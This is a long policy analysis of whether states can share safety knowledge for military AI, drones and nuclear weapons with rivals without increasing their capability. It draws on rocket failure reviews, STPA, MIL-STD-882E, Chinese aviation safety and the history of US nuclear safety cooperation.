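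So even if a document on testing AI is already public, sending an experienced tester to discuss it with a rival's engineers might add a lot to the rival's capability. The tester could look through the engineers' results and ask why a drone had missed the same tank on three flights.

### What carries over to AI

The worry about diagnostic methods also applies to AI. Suppose a drone's engineers blame a foggy lens for every mistake, and a visiting reviewer points out that the lens was clear on two of the flights. The engineers learn to check their explanations against all the data. They can then use that habit to find out why the drone attacks ambulances, but also why it overlooks tanks, and the reviewer has no way to limit them to the first use.

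The rocket cases are a poorer guide to how much military benefit would follow from sharing AI assurance knowledge. A rocket that fails usually doesn't deliver its payload, so helping to fix almost any fault also makes the equivalent missile more effective. Helping a drone miss fewer targets also makes it more effective, but helping it raise fewer false alarms does so much less.

Outside experience was also unusually valuable for rockets because failures are rare and expensive. China launched 57 Long March rockets in 29 years. A drone's developers can run its model on thousands of recorded pictures in a day, so they will find many of its faults without help. Outside experience would help them more with conditions they cannot easily reproduce, such as heavy jamming or enemy decoys.

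The methods for investigating rocket failures apply better to some parts of a drone than to others. Chinese engineers could eventually open the amplifier and look at the bad joints. Engineers can trace failures in a drone's radio, camera and ordinary software in much the same way, but its machine-learning model usually has no single broken part to find.

A military drone also has no insurers. China let foreigners examine its guidance unit because it wanted to keep selling launches, and even then it withheld part of its investigation. An armed force has no comparable reason to show its failures to a rival, and a reviewer who couldn't see them could offer only general advice. That advice would add less to the force's capability, but it would also help to prevent fewer accidents.

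## Can safety processes be shared without the technology?

Through process-level sharing, a state could teach a rival how to manage hazards without handing over any models, data or test results. It might pass on a method for analysing hazards, a table for ranking risks, and rules for reporting incidents, reviewing designs and approving changes. None of these contains facts about anyone's weapons, and the recipient would have to apply them to its own drones. Sharing them could still carry a risk, because a better-run weapons programme may also produce better weapons.

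### A hazard analysis of an armed drone

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is a method for finding dangerous situations before they cause an accident. In *STPA Introduction*, Thomas (2019) of MIT divides it into four steps. Analysts decide what to prevent, draw a diagram of who controls what, list the commands that could be dangerous, and work out how each could happen.

The analysis begins with losses, such as the death of civilians or an accidental clash with a neighbouring state. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss in the worst circumstances. For example, if a drone fires without a valid approval, it may hit an empty field, but people will die if there is a bus below.

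The diagram consists of control loops. The operator sends the drone commands (attack, abort, return) and receives video and the drone's position. The operator acts on beliefs about what the drone is doing, and those beliefs can be wrong. *STPA intro* (Thomas, 2020) gives an aviation example in which a pilot raises the aircraft's nose at low speed, believing that the engines are adding thrust.

A command can be unsafe in four ways: it is missing when the system needs it, given when it does harm, badly timed, or too long or too short. Suppose the drone's video reaches the operator three seconds late. A bus travelling at 54 km/h covers 45 metres in that time, so the operator may approve an attack on a tank that seems to be alone when the bus is already beside it. The camera, the radio and the operator all work as intended, so a search for broken parts would miss this danger.

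| Step | Generic instruction | What the drone's owner fills in |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | List the losses, and the states that could lead to them | Civilians die; the drone fires while civilians are close to the target |
| Control structure | Draw every command and every kind of feedback | One operator, one radio link, video that arrives three seconds late |
| Unsafe control actions | Check each command for the four ways it can be unsafe | The operator approves an attack when a bus is near the tank |
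| Loss scenarios | Ask why a controller would do this | The operator sees the road as it was three seconds ago |
| Constraints | Turn each finding into a rule that the system must enforce | The drone rejects any approval based on video more than one second old |

The recipient supplies everything in the last column. The middle column is already public. Anyone may use the text of the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) for non-commercial purposes, and a Japanese government agency hosts an MIT tutorial on STPA.

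However, the method can also be used for goals other than safety. The handbook's sample list of losses, which the software organisation Eclipse Foundation reproduces, includes the loss of a "defense mission". *STAMP/STPA Intermediate Tutorial*, Thomas's tutorial on the Japanese site, analyses a chemical plant and lists both a release of toxic gas and being unable to make the product as hazards. A recipient could just as easily enter "the tank escapes" and get a list of reasons why its attacks fail.

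The recipient also chooses the remedy. The constraint in the table only limits what the drone can do. If engineers shortened the video delay instead, the operator would see the bus in time but would also be better at hitting moving tanks.

### Ranking risks and keeping records

Gill (2012), in *MIL-STD-882E*, lists the eight elements of the US Defense Department's system safety standard, MIL-STD-882E. They run from documenting the approach, through assessing and reducing each risk, to accepting the remaining risk and managing it for the rest of the system's life. American developers must also assess AI and autonomous weapons this way, according to AcqNotes' *MIL-STD-882E System Safety*.

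The standard's risk matrix combines how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. The worst of its four severity categories covers any death, or a loss of at least $10 million. The mildest covers losses below $100,000 and injuries that don't cause anyone to miss a day of work. In an earlier version of the standard, "remote" meant a chance between one in a million and one in a thousand for a single item, according to 2005 slides from the American defence industry association NDIA.

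To use the matrix, the recipient needs facts about its own force. Suppose each drone flies 50 missions in its life and has a 1 in 100,000 chance per mission of destroying a bus by mistake. Its lifetime risk is

50 × 0.00001 = 0.0005

which counts as remote. But if the force has 1,000 such drones, the chance that at least one of them destroys a bus is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)^1000 ≈ 0.39

The giver can teach this calculation without learning any of the numbers. A completed matrix would be as revealing as a completed assurance case.

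The probability of a software error may be unknown, so the standard also ranks software by how much control it has. Whitford lists five categories, from autonomous down to no safety impact. Software that lets a drone attack on its own would be in the top category, and software that only advises an operator would be lower. An MIT thesis, *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), goes further and replaces probability with a measure of how well the safeguards work, derived from STPA.

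The other processes can be divided in the same way:

- For incident reporting, the giver supplies a form and a rule on who must receive it, and the recipient supplies the incidents.
- For independent review, the giver supplies the rule that reviewers must not answer to the programme's manager, and the recipient has to find qualified people and let them see everything.
- For change control, the giver supplies the rule that nobody installs a new version before it has passed the old tests, and the recipient supplies the tests.
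- For documentation, the giver supplies a list of records to keep, and the recipient writes them.

Rules such as change control are hard to limit to safety. Change control would catch a retrained model that had started to mistake ambulances for tanks, but it would also catch one that had become worse at finding tanks.

A process can also be too general to help much. According to the NDIA slides, the version before MIL-STD-882E specified what developers had to do but not how, and left out detailed tasks that earlier versions had contained. Users found it watered down, and the drafters of 882E restored the tasks. Anyone sharing safety procedures may make the same mistake by removing everything specific from them.

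### Which kinds of cooperation look safest?

The most careful public comparison is by Bucknall and colleagues, who identify four risks when rivals cooperate on AI safety. As mentioned earlier, the work might advance AI in general or help a rival catch up. It might also expose secrets about other strategic technology, such as weak points in a country's computer networks, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. They assess four areas of work for these risks.

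| Area | Reasons to expect little risk | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Verification: checking claims about AI, such as how much computing a developer used | It confirms a stated claim and need not uncover anything new | Inspectors might learn how a data centre protects itself, or a partner might build in a way to fake compliance |
| Protocols: agreed procedures and best practice | They write down what all parties already know, and nobody needs access to an AI system | A state might steer a standard to suit its own companies |
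| Infrastructure: shared computers and software tools | Much of it exists already, and partners could notice misuse of a shared system | Computers bought for safety research can also train dangerous models |
| Evaluations: tests of a system's abilities and safety | Measuring a system does not in itself improve it | Testers' tricks for getting the best out of a model also make it more capable |

They judge verification and protocols less challenging than infrastructure and evaluations, mainly because work on verification and protocols can stay within what both sides already know. For verification, they point to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution. To show how a testing technique can improve the models themselves, they cite the instruction to "think step by step", which raised language models' scores on many tasks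 and later became part of how some models work. They don't conclude that rivals should avoid infrastructure and evaluations, since a test for biased answers, for example, reveals much less than a test of skill at cyberattacks.

The ranking is a judgement based on examples, and it covers AI safety in general. Some of the risks are worse for weapons. A dispute over a civilian standard might lose a company some sales, but a detailed protocol for testing drones against jamming might reveal as much as a test plan. Bucknall and colleagues accept that the risk depends on how specific a protocol is, and they suggest avoiding detailed best practice on national security.

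### If both sides already know it, why share it?

If both sides already know what a protocol contains, sharing it is probably safe but of doubtful value, because neither side learns anything. If only the giver knows, the recipient learns something that may improve its weapons. Bucknall and colleagues' ranking does not settle whether sharing protocols is worthwhile, because they did not set out to measure the benefits of cooperation.

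One answer is that organisations often fail to act on what they know. The recipient's engineers surely know that radio links fail. But if their commanders reward them only for destroying targets, perhaps nobody has checked what the drone does when it loses its link near a border. Requiring a named officer to sign a form with an entry for lost links makes someone responsible for checking. In that case the process changes how the recipient spends its effort, even though it contains no new idea.

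Sharing safety processes could either reduce or raise the recipient's capability. Suppose 18 of its 20 engineers work on hitting targets and 2 on preventing accidents, and the new process moves 3 from the first group to the second. Work on hitting targets falls by a sixth. But if better records and earlier discovery of faults also save all 20 engineers a quarter of their time, the recipient can put that time, equal to 5 engineers, into hitting targets, which more than replaces the 3 who moved. The giver doesn't control how many engineers move or how much time is saved. It can make a gain in capability less likely by sharing procedures for preventing harm to outsiders, such as those covering border crossings and civilian vehicles, and keeping back general methods for running an engineering programme.

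A shared vocabulary is useful even if both sides' procedures are equally good, because its value comes from both sides using words the same way. Suppose a drone fires across a border and its owner sends the message "uncommanded release after lost link". If both staffs have agreed that this means the drone fired without an operator's approval, the other side can understand the claim within minutes. Otherwise, it may lose those minutes wondering whether "uncommanded" means that a junior officer gave the order. Bucknall and colleagues propose a common definition of an AI incident as a starting point, and the reporting channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 would need such a definition. Shared terms help more with quick understanding than with trust, since a state could still use them to lie about a deliberate attack.

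### Chinese air safety

Civil aviation has a long record of one country sharing safety processes with another that later became its rival. Five crashes in China killed 310 people in the second half of 1992, according to the Los Angeles Times' *China's Aviation Agency Assailed on Safety* (1993). By 2007, Boeing calculated that Chinese airlines' accident rate had improved roughly tenfold since the mid-1990s, according to Pasztor's *How China Turned Around A Dismal Air-Safety Record* (2007).

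The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had been involved throughout. *Celebrating a History of Excellence* (Kraus 2010), an official history, dates the modern cooperation to 1982, when a Chinese delegation took a five-week course on how the FAA certifies aircraft. China later modelled its own regulator on the FAA. Boeing and the FAA helped it rewrite its rules, and Boeing gave free courses in safety management.

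For years this was not enough. A joint review reported in March 1997 that China's regulator met international standards for safety oversight but needed more resources to keep up with the growth in flying. Yet Fuller notes in *China's Air Safety Overhaul* that crash rates stayed high in the late 1990s. In April 2002 an Air China jet hit a hillside in South Korea, killing 129 people. Investigators found that the pilots had not prepared properly for the approach.

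The Chinese government then put Yang Yuanyuan in charge of the regulator and made clear that the job depended on results. Yang restricted new airlines, warned that those failing to meet requirements would have to leave the market, let foreign investigators visit crash sites, and allowed an international airline association to audit Chinese carriers. Voss (2007), then president of the Flight Safety Foundation, credited a regulator that had the authority and resources to act. Fuller gives more weight to copying good rules from abroad. The timing doesn't show which mattered more, because Yang expanded foreign help and enforcement together. But the 1990s suggest that the advice did little until someone enforced it.

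The improvement was probably real, though some early praise went too far. Pasztor reported that Chinese airlines had flown 8.5 million hours since late 2004 without a jet crash, the best record in the world for that period. But with a true rate of one crash every 2.8 million hours, there would still be about a 5 per cent chance of no crashes in that time. The longer record is more convincing. McDonald (2022), in *China Eastern crash is rare disaster for state-run airlines*, found that no commercial flight crash had killed more than five people between 2010 and March 2022, when a jet crashed with 132 people aboard.

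The United States also benefited. American regulators visited China to learn how its airlines used satellite navigation to reach difficult mountain airports. But both sides had reasons to cooperate that armed forces would not have. Chinese officials knew that the FAA could restrict Chinese flights to the United States, and Boeing wanted safe customers who would keep buying aircraft. The openness that helped the airlines apparently did not extend to China's armed forces. McDonald notes that they have had fatal crashes too, but that few details are available.

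### Did the help also build better aircraft?

Cooperation with the FAA improved China's ability to test aircraft. From 2007 the FAA posted staff in China to help its regulator certify the ARJ21, a regional jet made by the state company COMAC. They watched tests, commented on test plans and trained Chinese officials on the job. The ARJ21 needed six years of flight tests and 3,418 reports to get its Chinese certificate, according to the World Economic Forum's *The future of China's first homegrown commercial jet* (2015). COMAC's project chief said the experience would make it easier to test the company's next aircraft, the C919. A research institute that tested the ARJ21's structure said it had improved its equipment and methods along the way (Wang, *Jet closer to market-entry clearance*, 2015).

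The gain in speed was modest. The C919 first flew in May 2017 and received its Chinese certificate in September 2022, about nine months faster than the ARJ21, though it is a larger aircraft. COMAC also lacked technical know-how that access to the public rules did not provide. AIN's *Comac C919 Stumbles on FAA Flight Deck Standards* (2018) describes the company's engineers going back over the cockpit design because of an American rule on how pilots use their controls.

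China learned to show that an aircraft was safe without learning to make it light, so the ARJ21 was certified but was not a good product. Aboulafia (2025), in *Made in China 2025*, compares it with its closest competitor, the Brazilian E175. Both carry 78 passengers and use basically the same engines, but the ARJ21 weighs 55,017 pounds empty and the E175 weighs 48,260, which makes the ARJ21 14 per cent heavier and more expensive to fly.

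Jet engines are the clearest evidence that safety processes can be shared without the technology. According to Aboulafia, who calls engines the weakest link in China's civil aviation plans, all three Western makers of large commercial jet engines refused to give China any meaningful design or production technology. Decades of help with safety rules did not make up for that. Aboulafia attributes China's progress elsewhere in aviation to patience, state support, compulsory orders from state airlines, and joint ventures that required foreign companies to transfer technology. ITIF's *COMAC China's Looming Threat to Global Aviation Industry* puts government subsidies to COMAC at $72 billion or more. Compared with these factors, the FAA's help probably had a small effect on China's industry, though nobody has measured it separately.

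Help with manufacturing can carry over to military work more easily than help with regulation. *Ready for Takeoff*, a RAND study by Cliff, Ohlandt and Yang, concluded that foreign involvement in China's civil aerospace industry had unquestionably contributed to its military capabilities, but that the size of the contribution was hard to measure. They thought that even making parts to Western specifications trained Chinese factories, some of which also produced military aircraft. The Long March reviews raised the same concern about quality control. Making every part the same is a more general skill than a regulator's ability to check a cockpit design, because a factory can use it on any product.

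For military AI, a rule that a drone must return home when it loses its link is closer to the regulator's knowledge, while a system for catching every fault in a new model is closer to the factory's. The FAA's experience also suggests that written rules achieve little unless people who have used them help put them into practice. A provider could send such people to work through an invented drone with the recipient's engineers. The engineers would then analyse their own drones without showing them to the visitors, who could not tell whether the method had been applied properly.

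## Where did nuclear safety help end and weapon design begin?

The United States has several times had to decide whether to help another nuclear power keep its weapons from exploding by accident or falling into the wrong hands. It shared some safety measures readily, shared only the idea behind others, and kept the rest to itself. Much depended on how close a measure was to the weapon's inner workings. An outsider can help build a fence around a bomb without knowing anything about the bomb, but can't help make its explosive safer without learning or revealing how a bomb works.

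### From the fence to the core of the warhead

The table starts outside the weapon and moves inwards.

| Measure | What it does | What an outside helper has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Guards and fences | Keep unauthorised people away from the weapon | The layout of the site |
| Two-person rule | Forbids anyone to be alone with a weapon, so that one person can stop another from misusing it | How the force staffs its sites |
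| Early PALs | Keep the weapon from being armed until someone enters a code | Roughly how crews arm the weapon |
| Late PALs | Do the same from deep inside the weapon, limit wrong guesses, and can disable the weapon if someone tampers with it | Much of the weapon's electrical design |
| Environmental sensing devices | Keep the weapon from arming until sensors register the conditions of a real flight | How the missile or bomb flies |
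| Insensitive explosives | Are very unlikely to go off in a fire or a crash | How the explosive sets off the nuclear reaction |
| One-point safety | Prevents a nuclear explosion if the conventional explosive goes off by accident | The same, in more detail |

The first two measures have nothing to do with nuclear technology, and banks use both. President Kennedy ordered early PALs for American nuclear weapons in Europe in 1962. These early locks were also easy to explain, and an engineer who heard the idea could design one without seeing an American version.

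A skilled thief with enough time might have got round an early lock, so later designers put theirs deeper in the weapon. That made the locks better but much harder to share. To explain why nobody can bypass a lock, its designer has to describe what surrounds it, which would help anyone who wanted to break into an American weapon. An environmental sensing device raises a different problem because it has to distinguish a missile launch from a lorry crash. Its designer therefore needs to know how hard the missile accelerates and for how long, which are facts about the missile's performance.

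The last two measures concern the warhead itself. A warhead contains conventional explosive, which sets off the nuclear reaction. One-point safety, according to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, means that the warhead will produce no significant nuclear yield if this explosive accidentally goes off at any single point. The American standard allows at most a one in a million chance of a yield greater than that of four pounds of TNT. Engineers can't show this by testing alone. To be 95 per cent confident of meeting the standard, they would need n accidents staged without a failure, where

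(1 − 0.000001)^n = 0.05, so n ≈ 3 million

The United States has carried out only 1,054 nuclear tests, so its engineers have to calculate how a warhead would behave in an accident from what they know about its parts and materials. A similar calculation predicts how well the weapon will work when its explosive goes off as intended. An expert who helped a rival calculate accident behavior correctly would therefore also be helping it predict the weapon's performance.

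Help with insensitive explosives can't be separated from weapon design either. These explosives release less energy for their weight than ordinary ones, so a designer has to rework the warhead to use them, and will probably want a nuclear test to check that it still explodes when it should.

### What the United States shared, and with whom

In a 2024 study, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding tried to explain why the United States shared nuclear safety technology with some rivals but not others. He compared four cases, using archives and 20 interviews.

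| Recipient | Period | Technology | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–63 | Simple PALs | Shared the idea |
| China | 1990–99 | Complex devices | Withheld them |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex devices | Withheld them, but gave about $100 million of basic help |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex monitoring systems | Shared them |

Ding's explanation begins with the technology's complexity. For a simple lock, American officials could tell their Soviet counterparts that such locks existed and why they were useful, and Soviet engineers could do the rest. A complex device also depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that engineers pick up by working with experts and can't fully write down. They have to learn which parts fail, which tests give misleading results and what to do when two safety features interfere with each other.

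To pass this on, engineers from both countries have to work together for a long time, which is risky for each side. The giver's engineers may accidentally reveal how their own weapons work. The recipient's engineers have to discuss their weapons, and may wonder whether a foreign device contains a hidden way to disable them. Ding argues that governments accept these risks only when experts on the two sides already trust each other. American and Russian weapons scientists had built that trust by the time they worked on monitoring, but their counterparts in China and Pakistan had not.

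The theory fits all four cases, but four cases in which the same country gave the help can't rule out other explanations. Russia and China differed in how much they could learn from the Americans, as well as in trust. Hecker, who directed the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory from 1986 to 1997, notes that Americans worked with the Russians as peers, whereas China "would clearly have more to learn". The Soviet Union had carried out 715 nuclear tests and China only 45 or 46. A careless remark might have saved a Chinese designer years of work even if a Russian designer would have learned nothing from it. A government that cared only about capability uplift might therefore have made the same choices.

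The United States also had an unusual reason to help Russia. After the Soviet Union broke up, its nuclear complex was short of money and in political turmoil, and American officials feared that weapons or nuclear materials would go missing. Hecker expected to find similar turmoil in China but didn't.

An older episode fits the theory less well. In 1982 Harold Agnew, a former director of Los Alamos, visited China's nuclear test site as a private citizen. His hosts asked for help with PALs, and he took the request to Washington. According to Hecker, Department of Energy officials refused, saying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not allow it. This was a weak reason, because the treaty forbids helping states without nuclear weapons to build them, but it counts China among the states that have them, and PALs are locks rather than weapons. Unless the Chinese were asking for the more advanced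 kind of lock, Washington could have told them what it had told Moscow 20 years earlier, which required little tacit knowledge or trust.

The refusal may have achieved very little. By 1994 Hecker and his colleagues thought China might have obtained help with PALs from Russia instead. If so, China got the locks anyway, and the United States lost a chance to learn how China controlled its weapons.

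### Helping without telling

Ding describes two ways in which experts got around secrecy. One was TOBOS, a joint American and Russian project on monitoring nuclear weapons. Monitoring can be done from outside the weapon, so engineers designing a container sensor that detects heat, movement or an opened lid need to know a good deal about the container but very little about the warhead. In principle, each side can then discuss the sensors in detail without revealing anything about the warhead.

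The other was "negative guidance". The recipient's experts describe what they plan to do, and the giver's experts say only whether the plan is on the right track. The giver hands over no drawings, numbers or materials.

Such answers can still be worth a great deal. Suppose a country's designers have eight possible approaches to a problem. Only one works, they have no idea which, and trying each takes six months. If they try them one after another, they will on average go through 3.5 failures before they reach the right one, so a foreign expert who rejects each bad idea as soon as he hears it saves them

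3.5 × 6 months = 21 months

If the expert will answer yes-or-no questions about groups of approaches ("is it one of these four?"), three answers are enough to find the right one among up to eight. Twenty answers could identify one possibility among more than a million.

The rule therefore limits how help is given but not what it is about. A recipient could ask whether a switch will stay open in a fire, or whether a smaller warhead will still work, and be told "no" in either case. The answer about the switch would probably prevent accidents, while the answer about the warhead would mainly help the recipient build better weapons.

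### Yes-or-no answers and French warheads

The United States used negative guidance with France in the 1970s. Richard Ullman, a political scientist at Princeton, revealed this in 1989 after interviewing former officials. A summary on History News Network calls the method "20-questions style" and reports his finding that it helped the French perfect their warheads.

France, an ally, had built a nuclear force against American wishes. President Nixon decided that since he couldn't stop the French programme, the United States might as well have a stake in it. By early 1973, according to the U.S. State Department's *France, 1973–1976*, he had told the Defense Department to continue limited help with missiles. American law made it much harder to help with the warheads. In Ullman's reading, the law allowed weapons cooperation only with Britain.

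*Nuclear Cooperation with France* (Sonnenfeldt, 1973), a White House memorandum from September of that year, described six proposed areas of work to Henry Kissinger, the president's national security adviser. They included radar and satellite warning, missiles with several warheads, and help with underground testing. On the warhead itself, an American official would give negative guidance to help the French choose a technical approach to the "trigger", which sets off the fusion reaction. The first meeting was due in mid-October, and later talks might cover more general warhead problems.

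The same papers deal with safety separately. An American official could discuss safety techniques and particular devices with a French counterpart, as long as the discussion did not let the French infer how Americans designed their warheads. This limit shows that officials thought a conversation about safety could give away a design.

The French had less reason to keep the subjects apart. In a list of requests attached to the memorandum, they asked for advice on making triggers smaller and lighter, both to harden them and to achieve what they called "autosafety", apparently meaning safety built into the design. Hardening protects a warhead against the effects of an enemy's defences. Good advice on this one request could have made French warheads safer and tougher, and made it easier to fit several on one missile. Another item lists safety devices alongside firing devices and better explosives.

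American officials understood that they could help the French just by telling them which approaches would not work. William Hyland, a member of Kissinger's staff, wrote in August 1973 that the French were putting their requests as questions so that they could avoid "dead ends", and that the Americans could probably steer them away from major pitfalls. He also warned that agreeing in principle to work on warhead design would cross a line that no earlier cooperation had crossed.

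Whether the guidance improved French weapons is harder to establish, because the papers show what officials planned but not what they said in the meetings. William Burr, the historian who published the documents, thought that the guidance might have been given outside White House control and that much remained to be learned, in a passage quoted by the blogger Pete (2020). Ullman was more careful than the summary suggests. He wrote, as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Shared A-Secrets With France*, that much of the technology was unclassified and that the exchanges had mostly "steered away from the actual design of nuclear weapons". The French security scholar Bruno Tertrais goes further in WMD Junction's *US-French Nuclear Cooperation*, concluding that, as far as outsiders know, Washington never gave France a warhead design or anything else that France could not have developed on its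 own.

These accounts are compatible. France could have found the right trigger by itself, but found it sooner because an American indicated which ones were wrong. The capability uplift would then be the time saved. The 21 months in the example above show how large that saving might be, though the real figure is unknown. The gain in missiles is less doubtful, since a Pentagon spokesman told reporters in 1989 that the cooperation had improved the "operational effectiveness and survivability" of France's strategic missile systems.

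Washington offered the guidance on triggers because it wanted France to have a stronger force, so none of this should be counted as safety advice that leaked into weapons. The French case still shows that experts can help with weapon design by saying only "yes" or "no", so a government that permits negative guidance on safety has to control the questions as well as the answers.

In practice the two governments ran safety and weapons work together. *Ballistic Missile and Nuclear Safety Program* (Walsh, 1974), a Pentagon summary, covers missile help and nuclear safety talks in a single memorandum. When the governments amended their agreement in 1985, they allowed exchanges about the "safety, security and reliability" of nuclear activities and installations. The French case therefore offers no example of a safety channel that stayed separate from weapons work. It doesn't prove that the subjects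 are inseparable, because allies have little reason to separate them.

Negative guidance also requires the recipient to show its plans to the foreign expert, who learns from the questions what the recipient's weapons look like and where its designers are stuck. Sonnenfeldt counted the resulting influence as an advantage for the United States, because he expected the programme to make France somewhat dependent on American advice and to let Washington control how much it gave and how fast. France could accept that from an ally, but a rival would have to assume that the expert's government would use what it learned against it in a war.

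### Safer warheads and new warheads from the same tests

Hecker's history, published in July 2026, describes a case in which American help did not extend to the warhead. Hecker visited China twice in 1994, and that year he and his Los Alamos colleagues wrote a paper for the Department of Energy on what they had learned from Chinese weapons scientists. They concluded that China's designers had concentrated on making their weapons reliable and relied on strict handling rules to keep them safe. The warheads did not appear to be one-point safe or to contain insensitive explosives yet.

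A warhead can work every time its owner wants it to and still be dangerous if someone drops it. China's engineers had evidently learned a great deal about reliability without solving safety, so the two kinds of knowledge can't be identical, even in the core of a weapon. Some safety features make a warhead slightly less reliable, as an authorisation code does for a drone.

But China improved the safety of its warheads while designing new ones. In October 1994, Hecker's hosts told him that they needed a few more nuclear tests to improve safety before they signed the treaty banning such tests. They carried out one that week without his knowledge. According to a 2025 book by the Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, which Hecker cites, the test demonstrated the main principles of a second generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. China reported success with insensitive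 explosives in its last test, on 29 July 1996. Zhang counts seven tests between 1992 and 1996 and says they produced lighter, smaller and safer warheads.

Hecker's hosts may have told him the truth about safety without mentioning their other aims. A designer who changes the explosive has to redesign the warhead anyway, and might as well make it smaller at the same time. The tests were also scarce. Suppose China needed one of the seven for the new explosive, and American advice had made that test unnecessary. China could then have used all seven tests, instead of six, on other features of its warheads. The advice would have strengthened its arsenal even if it had dealt only with preventing accidents. A country giving such advice can't avoid this by limiting what it says to safety, because the recipient gains a test it would otherwise have needed for safety.

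Safety help would also have had a benefit. A warhead that isn't one-point safe could produce a nuclear explosion after a fire or road accident, and in a crisis a government might mistake that for an attack. Hecker thought the benefit worth pursuing, and after his October visit he recommended nuclear weapons safety as one of four areas of cooperation.

The State Department chose to begin with a much narrower programme on nonproliferation and the protection of nuclear materials, overseen by a group of six government bodies. Its high point was a week in Beijing in June 1998, when the two sides demonstrated how to guard, measure and track nuclear material. In terms of the table at the start, American help stayed close to physical security.

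That was easier to share but less interesting to the people who built China's weapons. After the visit, China's weapons laboratory sent Hecker a list of eight subjects on which it wanted to cooperate. The list included laser fusion experiments, shock wave physics and computational physics, all useful in weapons research. It also included safeguarding nuclear material but not weapons safety, although his hosts had shown interest in weapons safety in conversation. Ten years later, one of the laboratory's former heads told Hecker that only about 100 of its 20,000 employees worked on protecting nuclear material and related tasks. Those who want to share only safety knowledge may find that the recipient's best engineers are more interested in other subjects.

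The programme ended in 1999 after the Cox report, the congressional study that also condemned the American reviews of Chinese rocket failures, accused China of stealing designs for American warheads. Suspicion fell on Los Alamos, American officials and members of Congress discouraged further contact, and the Chinese government cut its ties with the American laboratories. When Los Alamos tried to revive the programme a few years later, a Chinese general wanted a letter stating that the earlier cooperation had been legal and had benefited both sides. Officials in Washington were willing to write that it had been legal but could not agree that it had been beneficial.

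Help with China's civilian nuclear sites resumed. Before the 2008 Olympics, for example, the United States and China improved protection at 11 facilities holding radioactive material. Hecker believes that some of this knowledge reached the military sites through Chinese civilian institutes, but he says he isn't sure how much, because the Americans had lost their direct contact with the weapons scientists.

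His account raises a more general doubt about which knowledge is safe to share. He thinks China was more interested in how American laboratories worked than in particular secrets. Research methods can stay useful long after facts about a particular weapon are out of date. China went on to rebuild its weapons laboratory on the American model, with large experiments, powerful computers and its own graduate school, which had 1,266 students at the end of 2021. One purpose of the school is to preserve tacit knowledge now that nobody can learn by taking part in a full nuclear test.

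If Hecker is right, process knowledge may help a rival's weapons programme more in the long run than a stolen drawing would. But China learned most of it from scientific visits, published work and researchers who returned from American universities. The laboratory programme was too short and too narrow to have contributed much. Hecker has an interest in the matter, because he helped to create the programme and is defending it against critics. A government panel that reviewed the spying allegations in 1999 judged that espionage had probably speeded up parts of China's weapons programme, though more by informing Chinese designs than by letting China copy American ones. The panel also advised against ending contacts between the laboratories, because they might help with safety and the control of weapons.

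### AI has no single part to lock

A permissive action link (PAL) works because a nuclear weapon has a point where a lock can prevent it from being armed. An armed drone has a similar point in its release mechanism, where the owner can fit a coded lock so that a thief without the code can't fire the missile. However, the lock doesn't protect the AI model that recognises tanks. The model is a file of numbers, and a thief who copies the file can run it on another drone that has no lock. The owner could encrypt the file, but the drone has to decrypt it to use it, so a capable enemy with a captured drone might still recover it.

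The idea of depth applies to military AI better than the lock does. Guards, a rule that two people must approve an attack, and a code on the release mechanism all work without any knowledge of the model. Training the model to make fewer mistakes is more like working on the core of a warhead, because the same model weights determine whether it attacks an ambulance and whether it finds a tank. A state could help a rival with only the outer measures, as the United States did with Pakistan, but the rival's model would remain as prone to mistakes as before.

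Software also spreads faster than nuclear safety devices. A country that learns how to make a better lock still has to manufacture, install and maintain one for every warhead, which may take years, while a country that receives a working program can put it on thousands of drones within days and pass it to its allies. The safety benefit arrives much faster, but so does any gain in capability. The giver can't slow the process down if relations get worse, so Sonnenfeldt's hope of controlling the pace of advice would make little sense once the recipient has the program.

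A computer program also contains some of the know-how that nuclear engineers could pass on only in person. By Ding's reasoning, that should make it possible to share some complicated AI tools without years of joint work or much trust. The recipient's engineers would still have to judge what to test and whether to believe the results, and they might have to learn how to do that from people.

As with the rocket reviews, outside help would usually save a drone's developers less time. If they can test each of eight approaches on recorded images in two days, an expert who rejects the bad ones saves them a week on average, not 21 months. But if they asked whether a new radio would withstand the helper's jammers, they could learn from one honest "no" about a weakness they might otherwise discover only in a war.

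## Do safer weapons lead forces to take more risks?

A safety measure can strengthen an armed force without improving any of its weapons. An abort command doesn't help a drone find tanks, but a commander who can call off an attack may send the drone out more often, fly it closer to the enemy, or let one operator watch four drones instead of one. With 20 operators, that last change would let the force fly 80 drones at once instead of 20. Taking more risk because a safety measure has made each act less dangerous is called risk compensation. A state that shares a safety measure with a rival therefore has to predict how the rival's commanders will respond.

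### How much extra use cancels a safety gain

The number of accidents a force can expect is

accidents = accident rate × hours of use

Suppose a force flies its drones for 10,000 hours in a year of war, and the drones attack the wrong vehicle 4 times. An abort command then cuts the accident rate from 4 to 1 per 10,000 hours. The force can now fly four times as many hours before it again has 4 accidents a year. The last column of the table assumes the drones find one enemy tank for every 50 hours of flying.

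| Hours flown | Abort command | Accidents | Share of the safety gain lost | Enemy tanks found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | No | 4 | | 200 |
| 10,000 | Yes | 1 | None | 200 |
| 20,000 | Yes | 2 | One third | 400 |
| 40,000 | Yes | 4 | All | 800 |
| 60,000 | Yes | 6 | More than all | 1,200 |

At 20,000 hours, the force has half as many accidents as before but finds twice as many tanks. An opponent that had supplied the abort command would have prevented accidents, as it hoped, but would face a more dangerous force. The increase in danger would be smaller if the extra flights replaced artillery or crewed aircraft that would have found some of the same tanks.

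The table also assumes that the extra hours are no riskier than the old ones. If the force spends them near villages, where it has 3 accidents per 10,000 hours even with the abort command, it can add only 10,000 hours before the total returns to 4 accidents.

### Evidence from car safety rules

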